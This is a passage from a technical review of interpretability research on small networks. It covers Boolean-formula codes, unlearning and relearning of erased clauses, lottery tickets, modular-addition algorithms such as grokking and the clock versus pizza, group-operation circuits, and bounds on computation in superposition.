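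The comparison also makes the raw pattern count less convincing as a measure of coding. With 64 neurons, random signs alone give two patterns per clause, the level at which errors begin. A better measure would subtract the patterns found on sets of four variables that are not clauses. Without this correction, the count is most informative for formulas with few clauses, where the estimate is several times higher than chance.

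### More neurons with the same number of weights

The packing estimate depends on the product jl, the number of first-layer weights. In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) kept this number fixed and changed only how many neurons share the weights. They trained a network with 8 hidden neurons on eight clauses of four variables each, with no variable in more than one clause. They then split each neuron in two. Each half kept the weights for half of the inputs, with its other weights fixed at zero. They also removed a few more weights to offset the additional connections in the second layer. Then they trained both the original and the split networks further.

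The original network reached 78.7% accuracy on test inputs. The split network reached 99.4% when each clause's variables stayed together in the same half, and 88.7% when the inputs were divided at random. Both networks have about 8 × 32 = 256 non-zero first-layer weights, so a packing estimate based only on those weights is about 2 patterns per clause for both. The large difference in accuracy means that the number of clauses competing for the same neuron matters as well as the number of weights.

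The 99.4% needs some caution because splitting by clause gives the network part of the answer. The random split avoids this and still gains ten points. Kong and colleagues explain the gain by comparing how splitting affects codes and collisions. Suppose a neuron carries two clauses of four variables each, and each of the eight variables goes to one of two halves at random. A given clause stays intact with probability 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 1/8. Both clauses stay intact in the same half with probability 2 × (1/2)⁸ = 1/128. A collision is therefore much less likely than a code to survive the split, and if the original network carries a clause on several neurons, at least one copy is likely to survive.

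In further runs, the gain was largest when a network had many clauses relative to its number of neurons. With 8 neurons, the gain grew with the number of clauses up to about 16 and then levelled off. Kong and colleagues take this as a sign that even the wider network could no longer separate the clauses.

### What the signs leave out

Adler and colleagues acknowledge that what a network learns depends on the distribution of its inputs. In the hand-built example, the four-neuron code makes no errors if the network sees only inputs with at most two ones, so gradient descent is unlikely to add negative witnesses. If inputs with three ones are common, the same code fails. Uniformly random inputs would not suit the 16-input task, because its formula is true on about 90% of them.

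They also say that these runs do not involve real superposition. The 16-input network has two neurons for every clause, so its neurons are polysemantic because of how it was trained, not because it lacked room to keep the clauses apart. In the capacity experiment, errors begin at about one clause per neuron, so the networks that still work well are not computing many more features than they have neurons. Whether a toy network can compute that many is a separate question, and the theory on it concerns much larger networks.

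Most of the analysis covers networks with one hidden layer. In that layer's weight table, each column belongs to an input with a known meaning, and the columns can be sorted by clause. In the next layer, each column belongs to a neuron from the previous layer. These neurons usually have several meanings, so sorting whole columns no longer separates the features. Adler and colleagues discuss how the approach might extend to deeper networks but have no finished method.

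### Erasing a clause

Researchers can see where a clause sits in the weights of these networks, so the networks are also useful for studying unlearning, the attempt to remove knowledge from a model. Developers use unlearning to stop a model from producing private or harmful material, but the material often comes back after further training. In a large model, it is hard to tell whether the knowledge was still there or the model relearned it.

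Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, treated each clause as a piece of knowledge and erased one or two clauses from trained networks. They used 13 combinations of four to eight clauses with four to eight variables each, and compared three methods:

- Gradient ascent reverses training, raising the network's error on examples of the target clause.
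- The task vector method first trains the network further on the target clause, then subtracts the resulting change in the weights from the original network.
- Distillation trains a new network to imitate the old one, using only data without the target clause.

They tuned each method on a formula of four clauses so that the network missed every example of the target clause and still recognised as many examples of the other clauses as possible. They then trained the erased networks for up to 60 more steps and recorded when a network again recognised 80% of the target examples. The table gives the median number of steps this took for formulas without shared variables.

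| Erasure method | Training on the target clause | Training on the other clauses | Training on all clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 37 (54% of runs never recovered) | 9 |
| Task vector | 10 | 14 (17% never recovered) | 10 |
| Distillation | 17 | no run recovered | no run recovered |

Surprisingly, after gradient ascent or the task vector method erased a clause, many networks recognised it again when trained on new data that did not include it (middle column). This happened more often when clauses shared variables. All the task vector networks then recovered the clause, typically after 6 steps, and only 17% of the gradient ascent networks did not.

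The changes in the weights may explain this. Kodama and colleagues measured the cosine distance between the clause weights before and after erasure, which is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. It was at most 0.002 for gradient ascent and 0.017 for the task vector method. Both methods made a small change that stopped the network from reporting the clause but left the clause's code almost intact. For distillation, the distance was about 1.

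That last figure is weaker evidence of forgetting than it may seem, because the distilled network starts from new random weights, and its neurons would not line up with the old ones even if it had learned the target clause perfectly. The better evidence is that the network had no examples of the clause to learn from, and that training on the other clauses almost never brought the clause back. Oddly, training on all clauses also failed, even though these data include the target. Kodama and colleagues suggest that the new network's codes leave little room for another clause. The small learning rate and the 60-step limit might also be responsible, and longer runs would help to decide between the two explanations.

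Recovery on unrelated data could be an accident, because if erasure moves the weights only slightly, any further movement might undo it. To test this, Kodama and colleagues took each neuron's weights for each clause and calculated what fraction of their change during recovery lay along the line on which erasure had moved them. For networks retrained on unrelated clauses, the average fraction was between 0.96 and 1.00 after task vector erasure and between 0.77 and 0.99 after gradient ascent. These values are well above what a change in a random direction would give, which is about 0.42 for clauses of four variables and 0.29 for clauses of eight.

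They conclude that further training tends to restore the original code. The measurement only partly supports this, because the fraction has no sign and would be just as high if the weights had moved further away along the same line. The task may also explain some of the effect. All variables of a clause play the same role, so erasure and retraining are both likely to raise or lower their weights together, and two such changes lie along nearly the same line whether or not one reverses the other. A signed measure, or clauses whose variables differ in importance, would test the conclusion better.

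The recovery times depend only on how many target examples the network accepts, so a network that had become more likely to answer 1 in general would also pass the 80% mark. Ruling this out would require knowing the false-alarm rate at the moment of recovery.

### Which weights a small network needs

Codes can also help explain why some small parts of a network can be trained on their own. The lottery ticket hypothesis holds that a large network contains a sparse subnetwork, the "winning ticket", that can match the whole network's accuracy. To find one, researchers train the full network, keep only its most important weights, reset these to their starting values and train again with all the other weights fixed at zero. It is unclear what makes the chosen weights special.

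Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, examined the codes in networks trained on Boolean formulas. They placed another layer, called an embedding, before the network, so that the neurons receive mixtures of the input variables, as neurons in the middle of a deep network would. The codes then appear in the product C1 = W1C0, where W1 contains the first-layer weights and C0 the embedding weights, rather than in W1 itself. C1 shows how strongly each original variable acts on each neuron.

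Removing one entry of W1 can change a whole row of C1. Suppose an embedding turns two variables into x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, and a neuron gives them weights of 0.6 and 0.5. The neuron's total weight is 1.1 for x1 and only 0.1 for x2. Removing the smaller weight, 0.5, leaves a total of 0.6 for each variable, which is a clean code for x1 AND x2.

Something similar happened in one of Bebchuk and Shavit's runs. The full network reached an accuracy of 0.978, which fell to 0.725 when they kept only the largest 25% of its trained first-layer weights. Resetting those same weights to their starting values raised the accuracy to 0.856 before any retraining, and C1 contained many more codes than it had with all the starting weights. Retraining then raised the accuracy to 0.963.

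They then compared several ways of arranging the same number of weights. All the networks had 16 inputs, so a network with 16 neurons and no missing weights has 256 first-layer weights, as does one with 32 neurons and half of its weights removed. To choose a ticket, the researchers trained a full network with 32 neurons and kept the weights whose removal would hurt it most. The table shows averages over five random starts and three kinds of embedding. A code here means that all four weights of a clause have the right signs for the neuron's role and reach a minimum size.

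| Network | First-layer weights | Accuracy | Codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 neurons, all weights | 256 | 70.7% | 46 |
| 32 neurons, random half of weights | 256 | 73.6% | 98 |
| 32 neurons, ticket reset to its starting values | 256 | 76.7% | 107 |
| 32 neurons, all weights | 512 | 77.1% | 106 |

Spreading the weights over more neurons helps even when the weights are chosen at random, which agrees with the splitting experiment. Choosing the right weights adds a further improvement of about the same size. The ticket has only slightly more codes than the random network, but it recovered 53% of the full network's codes on the same neurons, compared with 20% for the random network.

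The difference is visible before retraining. Bebchuk and Shavit call a group of four weights a near-code if at least three of them match the required pattern. At the start, 37% of all groups were near-codes in both the ticket and the random network. But among the groups that later became codes, 69% started as near-codes in the ticket, compared with 55% in the random network.

Being close to a code is a looser condition for negative witnesses than for positive ones. Of the 16 ways to assign signs to four weights, 5 are within one sign of the all-positive pattern, but 11 are within one sign of some pattern with one positive and three negative weights. A high share of near-codes is therefore more informative for positive witnesses. This affects the comparison between the ticket and the random network less than it affects the raw percentages, provided that the two networks have a similar mix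 of positive and negative witnesses.

Many groups that started close to a code never formed one, especially on neurons that already had many near-codes. Some clauses' codes survived retraining but moved to another neuron. Bebchuk and Shavit therefore describe a ticket as a set of places where compatible codes can form, rather than a fixed list of lucky weights or neurons.

To test this account, the researchers chose which weights to keep early in training by how close each group was to a code, or how quickly it was approaching one. They tried networks with 16 and 32 neurons, 8 to 32 clauses, and 50% to 90% of the weights removed. These rules recovered substantially more codes than keeping the largest weights at the same stage, but the resulting networks were only slightly more accurate. A network can evidently be accurate without the codes the researchers look for. The rules also require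 knowing the clauses in advance, so nobody could apply them directly to a model whose features are unknown.

The choice of weights mattered less as the networks grew. With 128 neurons, and more clearly with 256, every selection rule gave nearly perfect accuracy, even when the formula had as many clauses as the network had neurons. This fits the packing estimate if the number of inputs grew with the width, as in the basic set-up, but it would contradict a rule of one clause per neuron. With equal numbers of neurons, inputs and clauses, the estimate rises from one pattern per clause at width 16 to 16 at width 256.

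## What did modular addition and group tasks show?

Adler and colleagues knew which clauses to look for before they examined a network's weights. Researchers studying modular addition knew the right answers but not how a network would compute them. With modulus 113, numbers wrap around after 112, so 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37. For *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network received each number as an unrelated symbol, so the input did not show that 38 comes after 37.

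### Addition as rotation

The network learned to place the numbers on circles and add them by rotation. For a whole number k, called the frequency, let w = 2πk/113. The algorithm then has three steps:

1. The embedding turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b.
2. The attention and neuron layers combine these into cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and into sin(w(a+b)) by a similar formula.
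3. The output layer gives each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc), which equals cos(w(a+b−c)).

The score is 1 when a+b−c is a multiple of 113, which makes c the right answer, and lower otherwise. The wrap-around needs no separate step because a full turn of the circle returns to the same point.

One frequency is enough in principle, but the right answer then scores only slightly higher than its closest rivals. For 100 + 50 with k = 1, the right answer 37 scores 1 and its neighbour 38 scores cos(2π/113), or about 0.9985, a gap of about 0.0015. The network converts scores to probabilities by exponentiating them, so it would have to multiply its scores by about 3,000 to make 37 a hundred times as probable as 38. Changing the frequency does not help, because 113 is prime. Every frequency places the 113 possible answers at the same points on the circle in a different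 order, so some wrong answer is always next to the right one.

Adding the scores for several frequencies helps, because the wrong answers that score almost as high as the correct one differ from frequency to frequency. The next table uses the five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found in their main network, with equal weights.

| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Sum |
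|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 (right) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
| 45 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 53 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

No wrong answer scores higher than 53 does, so the correct answer now leads by 2.4. Doubling the scores is enough to make the odds a hundred to one in its favor.

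The evidence that the network works this way is unusually strong. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explained over 85% of the variation in activity. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines, the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so what the sum left out was mostly noise. When they removed from the neurons' activations the ten directions that carry the five sines and five cosines, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 of uniform guessing.

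### Grokking

The network memorised the training pairs before it learned this algorithm. It soon answered all of them correctly but failed on unseen pairs, and its accuracy on those rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this late jump from memorising to generalising "grokking". Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022, in small transformers. According to *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025), some researchers suspected that the transformer design caused it, until others found it in other kinds of network.

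Barak and colleagues had already found gradual progress beneath a flat error curve in sparse parity. Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, so they could track its development directly with two metrics. The restricted loss measures how well the rotation algorithm works by itself, keeping only the terms for the five key frequencies in the scores. The excluded loss measures how well the network would do from memory. It removes those terms and is computed on the training pairs.

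| Passes through the data | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Training loss and excluded loss fell as the network memorised |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Restricted loss began to fall and excluded loss rose, while training and test loss stayed flat |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Test loss dropped suddenly and the weights shrank sharply |

The rise in the excluded loss is the most informative change. It means the network had started using the five frequencies even for pairs it had already memorised, thousands of passes before its test accuracy improved.

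Nanda and colleagues attribute the last stage to weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training. The rotation algorithm can work with smaller weights than memorisation needs, so once the network has learned it, weight decay removes the memorised answers. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or a similar penalty, and with enough training data the delay disappeared. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that a theory of competition between the two solutions also predicted two new effects, which experiments confirmed. In ungrokking, a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when it trains further on too little data. In semi-grokking, the late jump stops at partial accuracy.

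Researchers can use these measures to explain a jump only after it has happened, because computing them requires the key frequencies, which come from the fully trained network. Nanda and colleagues had no way to predict when the jump would occur.

### The clock and the pizza

Step 2 of the algorithm multiplies quantities from two different inputs. Attention can do this because it multiplies the information it moves by weights that also depend on the input. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested what happens without that ability by training two similar transformers on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had all its attention weights fixed at the same value, so its attention could only add the two embeddings. Both learned the task.

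They concluded that the ordinary transformer used the rotation algorithm, which they named the clock, and that the other used a new algorithm, the pizza. An ordinary clock face shows how the pizza works. The pairs 1 + 3, 12 + 4 and 9 + 7 all give 4. From the centre, the midpoints of the first two pairs lie in the direction of 2, and the midpoint of the third lies in the direction of 8. All three midpoints are on the line from 2 to 8, and each other answer has its own line through the centre. The network therefore has to find which line the midpoint is on, which amounts to finding the pair of opposite pizza slices that contains it.

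The midpoint's angle is half the angle of the sum, give or take a half turn, so the network has to double it. ReLU neurons can do this approximately. The absolute value |z| equals ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z), and |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The resulting score is

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c)),

which is the clock's score times a factor that depends on the distance between a and b.

That factor is a weakness of the pizza algorithm. On a clock face, 1 + 7 gives 8 and 2 + 8 gives 10, but both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the midpoint doesn't distinguish the two sums. With modulus 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but the factor still falls to about 0.03 for pairs that are nearly opposite. The network makes up for this by using several circles, on which different pairs are nearly opposite. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one of its circles, accuracy was 32.8%. With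 three circles it was 91.4%, compared with 100% for the ordinary transformer.

The factor also makes it possible to tell the two algorithms apart by the scores they produce. For single circles in the fixed-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores and the clock formula about 75%. Zhong and colleagues then trained networks at many attention strengths between the two extremes. Networks with weak attention tended to learn the pizza algorithm and those with strong attention the clock, with a fairly sharp boundary between the two. Wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the clock.

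Most of the networks fitted neither description. By the study's strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task arranged the numbers in circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. The others used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left unexplained.

### One algorithm after all?

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute how different the clock and the pizza are. They downloaded one network of each kind from Zhong and colleagues and examined the inputs to the neurons. For the neurons of one frequency, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in both networks, and the points formed the same filled disc, whereas a clean clock would give only the rim. The neurons of the supposed clock were also most active when a was close to b, a dependence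 on distance that had been considered the distinguishing feature of a pizza.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock does not arise in practice. Their evidence is good for the first layer, where the ordinary transformer evidently does not add the angles cleanly before its neurons act. But Zhong and colleagues also found a large difference in the final scores. On a scale from 0 (the scores depend heavily on the distance between a and b) to 1 (they do not), the fixed-attention network was at 0.17 and the ordinary one at 0.85. That difference remains even if both networks share the same first step. *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* (2026) studies modulus 113 and the same five key frequencies again, and measures how far the trained network's computation departs from exact multiplication of complex numbers, the idealised form of the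 clock.

A second proposal unites the two algorithms at a higher level. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) compare what networks learn to the Chinese remainder theorem, which implies that a number's remainders after division by 7 and by 13 determine it modulo 91. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 with remainders 3 and 10 is 10. The modulus 113 is prime, so it can't be split into smaller factors, but each frequency narrows down the answer in a similar, approximate way. For 100 + 50, frequency 14 gives a score above 0.9 to 17 candidates, which are 37 and the numbers up to eight steps of 8 away in either direction (29, 45, 21, 53 and so on). Frequency 41 does the same with steps of 11. Only 37 scores above 0.9 at all five frequencies.

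This account predicts how many frequencies a network needs. McCracken and colleagues prove a bound for randomly chosen frequencies. With four frequencies for modulus 113, or six for a modulus ten times as large, the right answer has at least a 50% chance of outscoring every other answer by more than a tenth of the number of frequencies. In their experiments, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus in clocks, pizzas and ordinary multilayer networks. The exception was a network with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding, which learned every frequency (56 for modulus 113).

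The unifying account covers more networks partly because it is less specific. It describes how the frequencies narrow down the answer but not how the network computes each one, which is where the clock and pizza descriptions differ.

### Groups and random seeds

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them, in which each element has an inverse that undoes it. Another is S5, the 120 ways of rearranging five items. Combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other, and the order matters. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed that networks use the same method to combine elements in any group.

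The method uses representations, which assign a matrix to each element so that multiplying two elements' matrices gives the matrix for their combination. In modular addition, the matrix for a is a rotation by the angle wa, so each frequency w gives one representation. The network would multiply the matrices for a and b, multiply the result by the inverse of the matrix for c, and score c by the sum of the final matrix's diagonal entries. This sum is largest when c is the right answer. For rotations, it equals 2cos(w(a+b−c)), twice the score in the Fourier algorithm.

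S5 has seven irreducible representations, which do not split into smaller ones. The "sign" representation records only whether a rearrangement takes an odd or even number of swaps. With the four-dimensional "standard" representation, a candidate answer's score is the number of items it puts in the right place, minus one. The right answer scores 4, and an answer with two items swapped scores 2.

In the main S5 network, scores from these two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's scores. Among the neurons linked to the standard representation, only 11% of the variation had the form that a matrix product would give. But removing that part raised the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, above the 4.79 that uniform guessing gives.

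The representations a network learned varied with the random seed (the number that fixes the starting weights). Over 50 seeds on S5, networks learned the sign and standard representations most often, three others less often, and the six-dimensional one never. The number of representations and the order in which they appeared also varied. One run grokked in two stages as it learned different representations at different times. Tests on seven groups, with four seeds for each of two architectures, gave similar results. The networks used solutions from the same family, but analyzing one network did not show which of those solutions another would use.

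### Three accounts of the same networks

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the S5 set-up, added S6, and reached a different conclusion. They found no evidence of matrix multiplication apart from the simple sign case. Instead, the neurons sorted rearrangements into cosets, such as the set of 24 rearrangements that move item 5 to place 1.

Suppose the network has to combine two rearrangements of five items, first y and then x. One neuron that Stander and colleagues describe assigns the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to places 1 to 5. It takes the value of the place whose contents x moves to place 1 and subtracts the value of the place where y puts item 5. If y puts item 5 in place 2 and x moves the contents of place 2 to place 1, the result is 2 − 2 = 0. If x instead leaves the contents of place 1 where they are, the result is 4 − 2 = 2, and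 the neuron fires. The neuron therefore fires only when the combination does not take item 5 to place 1, and the output weights then lower the scores of all 24 answers that put item 5 there.

An output of zero is weaker evidence, because ReLU also turns negative mismatches into 0. Stander and colleagues tested this by replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which makes the neuron respond to every mismatch. Accuracy stayed perfect and the average loss fell from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. The representation account gives no reason to expect this improvement.

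The final scores could not settle the dispute. With the standard representation, a candidate's score depends on how many items it puts in the right place, which is also the number of cosets of this kind that it shares with the right answer, so both accounts predict the same scores up to a constant. Both also predict that removing the relevant weights will ruin the network's performance. The evidence for cosets had to come from individual neurons. Over 99% of them met the study's criterion for concentrating on the cosets of some subgroup, and most were almost constant within each coset.

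In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) argue that both earlier teams had observed something real but had missed how the neurons work together. A neuron that uses one irreducible representation and is also constant on cosets must be built from a set of vectors that the representation only rearranges, which they call a ρ-set. The ρ-set for the standard representation has five vectors. The full circuit has a neuron for each of the 25 combinations of item and place, and all of them use the same five values for the places.

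The circuit works because its neurons share values. Any candidate answer puts five items in five places, so five of the 25 neurons can count against it. Before the ReLU, each of these neurons computes one value minus another. Across the five, every value is added once and subtracted once, so the results sum to zero. For the right answer, each result is zero, so none of the five neurons fires. If the five values are all different, a wrong answer has at least one nonzero result, so at least one result must be positive, and that neuron fires and counts against the answer. This argument would fail if the neurons used unrelated values, and the coset account does not include this sharing.

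The ρ-sets also explain why, across seeds, networks learned the standard representation more often than another four-dimensional one, even though the other performs better for weights of the same total size. The smallest ρ-set has 5 vectors for the standard representation and 10 for the other, so complete circuits need 25 and 100 neurons respectively. The main network in *A Toy Model of Universality* had only 128 neurons.

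To compare the accounts, Wu and colleagues turned them into proofs of accuracy. They used an explanation to build an idealised version of a trained network. They then calculated how far the right answer's score leads the others in the idealised network, and how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. If the lead on an input is larger than the possible difference, the real network must be right on that input. When an explanation is incomplete, the possible difference is large, so the explanation proves little about the real network's accuracy.

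They tried this on 100 networks trained on S5. The coset account gave a lower bound on accuracy of 0% for every network. The ρ-set account gave a lower bound of 50.4% on average, and at least 95% for 45 of the networks. Computing the ρ-set bound took 0.75 seconds per network, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input.

A guarantee near 100% is strong evidence for an explanation, but a guarantee of 0% is weaker evidence against one, since the proof may have given a weaker guarantee than necessary. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this about their coset proof. Their other check, which weakens the earlier evidence more, repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset account could not describe. The results pointed in the same direction as before, so the original results did little to confirm the coset account, even though different results could have refuted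 it.

The ρ-set account is also incomplete. In 45 of the 100 networks, the neurons did not share the same values or some of the 25 combinations were missing. These networks still answered correctly, so they must rely on something the account leaves out. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) studies theoretically what training produces on finite groups in general, again using irreducible representations as the basic units.

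### Exact symmetry as a strength and a limit

Researchers made this much progress because group tasks are exactly symmetric. Mathematicians had already listed the irreducible representations of these groups, so a researcher can transform any weight matrix and see which representations it contains. Symmetry also shortens the proofs. Wu and colleagues' idealised network treats all 14,400 pairs of elements in S5 the same way, so one run is enough to check it.

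Practical tasks rarely have such symmetry. Replacing one word with another does not change a sentence's meaning in a regular way, and nobody has a list of the components a language model might use. Researchers need such a list to define a restricted or excluded loss. Nanda and colleagues note that their measures apply only to small networks on one particular task.

Group tasks also give researchers less control than Boolean formulas do. Researchers can choose a larger modulus or a more complicated group, but they cannot make one part of the task rarer or more important than another without breaking the symmetry. Every frequency a network uses contributes to the score on every pair, so the features are never sparse. This makes group tasks poorly suited to studying superposition, which works best with sparse features. They are more useful for testing standards of evidence, because matching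 scores and successful ablations supported two conflicting accounts of the same networks, even though the researchers could inspect every weight and run every input.

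## Can a toy show a network computing more features than it has neurons?

Group tasks cannot answer this question, because their features are never sparse. Elhage and colleagues made sparsity adjustable. In their compression networks, a shorter list h = Wx of m numbers stores a list x of n features, and the reconstruction is ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where Wᵀ is the table W with its rows and columns swapped. In one line:

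x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each feature is 0 with a probability the experimenter sets, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. In the runs with 20 features and 5 numbers, the features also differed in importance. The training loss weighted the squared error on feature i by 0.7^i, so the twentieth feature counted about a thousandth as much as the first.

The smallest case, in which a network must store two equally important features in one number, shows why networks drop dense features but store sparse ones together. Suppose each feature is non-zero with probability p. The network can keep one feature and always output the average, p/2, for the other, which gives a total squared error of p/3 − p²/4. It can also store the difference x1 − x2 and make errors only when both features are non-zero, which gives a total squared error of p²/3.

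| p | Error if one feature is dropped | Error if both are packed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.003 |
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

Packing is better when p is below 4/7. If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, that threshold falls to 0.16, because packing also causes errors on the more important feature. An extra feature therefore does the least harm when it shares a dimension with another unimportant feature. This agrees with the trained networks, where packing began among the less important features and reached the most important ones only at higher sparsity.

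### Storing is not computing

These networks only store features. Each output has its own ReLU, so a network that compresses 20 features into 5 numbers still uses 20 ReLUs to recover them. Computation in superposition is the stronger claim that a layer computes more new features than it has neurons. Elhage and colleagues also put ReLUs in the middle of the network, but training set the biases so high that these neurons behaved linearly, since copying an input needs no ReLU.

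"Toy Models of Superposition" also trained networks with 40 hidden neurons to compute the absolute value of each of 100 inputs between −1 and 1, a task that needs a nonlinear hidden layer. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), each input needs two neurons, so 40 neurons can handle only 20 inputs if no inputs share neurons. When the inputs were sparse enough, the trained networks shared neurons between inputs.

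In one recurring pattern, a neuron computes ReLU(2x1 − x2/2), then adds half its activation to output 1 and twice its activation to output 2. If x2 = −1 and x1 = 0, the activation is 0.5, so output 2 correctly gets 1 but output 1 wrongly gets 0.25. If x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, the activation is 2, so output 1 correctly gets 1 but output 2 wrongly gets 4. Another neuron cancels this second error by pushing output 2 below zero, and the final ReLU then sets it to zero.

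This is real computation with shared neurons, but it is hard to say how much the sharing adds. Elhage and colleagues could not compare losses across sparsity levels, because changing the sparsity changes the task. Hänni and colleagues note that such toys depend on features of declining importance, and that the toys' inputs are not in superposition.

### Every pair at once

Hänni and colleagues proposed a cleaner test, the Universal-AND task. The inputs are m bits, at most s of which are 1, and the outputs are the ANDs of all m(m − 1)/2 pairs. For each pair, some weighted sum of the hidden layer's activations must equal the AND to within a small error on every allowed input. The outputs have no ReLUs, so the hidden neurons must do all the nonlinear computation.

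One construction gives each input a random code, which is the set of neurons it feeds with a weight of 1. Every neuron has a bias of −1, so it fires only when at least two of its inputs are 1. To read x1 AND x2, one averages the outputs of the neurons that belong to both x1's code and x2's code.

The codes must be large enough to overlap. With 100 neurons and codes of 10, each neuron in one code has a 10% chance of being in another, so two codes share one neuron on average. About a third of pairs then share no neuron and cannot be read at all. With 10,000 neurons and codes of 1,000, two codes share 100 neurons on average, three share 10, and four share 1. The next table gives the average reading for x1 AND x2 in this larger layer.

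| Inputs that are 1 | Activity in the 100 shared neurons | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| x1 and x2 | all output 1 | 1.00 |
| x1 and x3 | 10 output 1 | 0.10 |
| x3 and x4 | 1 outputs 1 | 0.01 |
| x1, x2 and x3 | 90 output 1, 10 output 2 | 1.10 |

The typical error is roughly equal to p, the fraction of neurons in each code, which is 0.1 here. Smaller codes would reduce the error, but two codes share only p²d of the d neurons, and this overlap must not get too small. A layer with error ε therefore needs on the order of 1/ε² neurons. The number of inputs affects this requirement only through logarithms, which allow for pairs and triples with unlucky overlaps.

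The savings appear only at large sizes. With 1,000 inputs, the 10,000 neurons cover 499,500 pairs. With 100 inputs there are only 4,950 pairs, so one AND neuron per pair would use fewer neurons and make no errors. The formula that Hänni and colleagues use for p, log²m/√d for m inputs and d neurons, gives a probability above 1 for 100 inputs unless the layer has at least about 450 neurons (using natural logarithms).

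They also prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random, untrained weights passes the same test. To read x1 AND x2 from it, one adds the activations of the neurons whose weights for x1 and x2 have the same sign and subtracts the activations of the others. A researcher could therefore find x1 AND x2 in a layer that was never trained.

### How many features fit

A layer in the middle of a network receives inputs that are already in superposition, and its small errors carry over to the next layer. Hänni and colleagues add an error-correcting layer after each computing layer to handle this. They prove that a network of width d can then emulate a Boolean circuit of width about d^1.5, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a width of 1,000 neurons, that is about 32,000. The proof assumes that at most s values are 1 at any layer of the circuit and that the circuit's depth is at most polynomial in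 its width. The required network width grows with s², and the network may fail on a negligible fraction of inputs.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, use a counting argument to limit how many ANDs a network can compute. If a fixed architecture must be able to compute any ordered list of ANDs, each list needs different weights. With 100 inputs, there are about 4,950^100 ordered lists of 100 ANDs, so the weights must hold about 1,200 bits, or 12 per AND. In general, m′ ANDs need on the order of m′ log m′ bits. A layer with n inputs and n neurons has n² weights, so if each holds a fixed number of bits, the layer can compute at most on the order of n²/log n ANDs.

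A network with 1,000 neurons can compute at most about 100,000 features, ignoring constants. This limit holds even if at most two inputs are 1 at once, and even if the network may be wrong on some fraction of inputs. The number of features that n neurons can merely represent may grow exponentially with n.

Adler and Shavit also give a construction that comes close to the limit. It computes m′ ANDs without error in a constant number of layers, using on the order of √m′ log m′ neurons. Where each input takes part in only a few ANDs, it gives every AND its own code and sends both inputs to that code. These feature channel codes later turned up in trained DNF networks. Where an input takes part in many ANDs, the input gets the code instead, as in the construction by Hänni and colleagues. The number of neurons grows quickly for denser inputs because it includes a factor of v·2^v, where v is the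 number of inputs active at once. This factor is 8 for two active inputs and 10,240 for ten.

The Universal-AND layer is compatible with this limit, even though its width grows only with logarithms of m while its outputs grow with m². The weights that pick out each pair belong to the readout, which does not count towards the size of the layer. The task is also always the same, so the weights have to specify at most the order of the outputs. Adler and Shavit require the outputs to be in superposition too, ready for the next layer, and their limit is weaker when the order of the outputs does not matter.

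### What training finds

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, tested whether gradient descent finds such constructions by training networks on Universal-AND, usually with 100 inputs, 1,000 hidden neurons and exactly three inputs set to 1. Of the 4,950 input pairs, only 3 then have an AND of 1, while 291 contain a single 1 and 4,656 contain none. A network could score well by always answering 0, so Newgas weighted the errors to make the three cases count equally.

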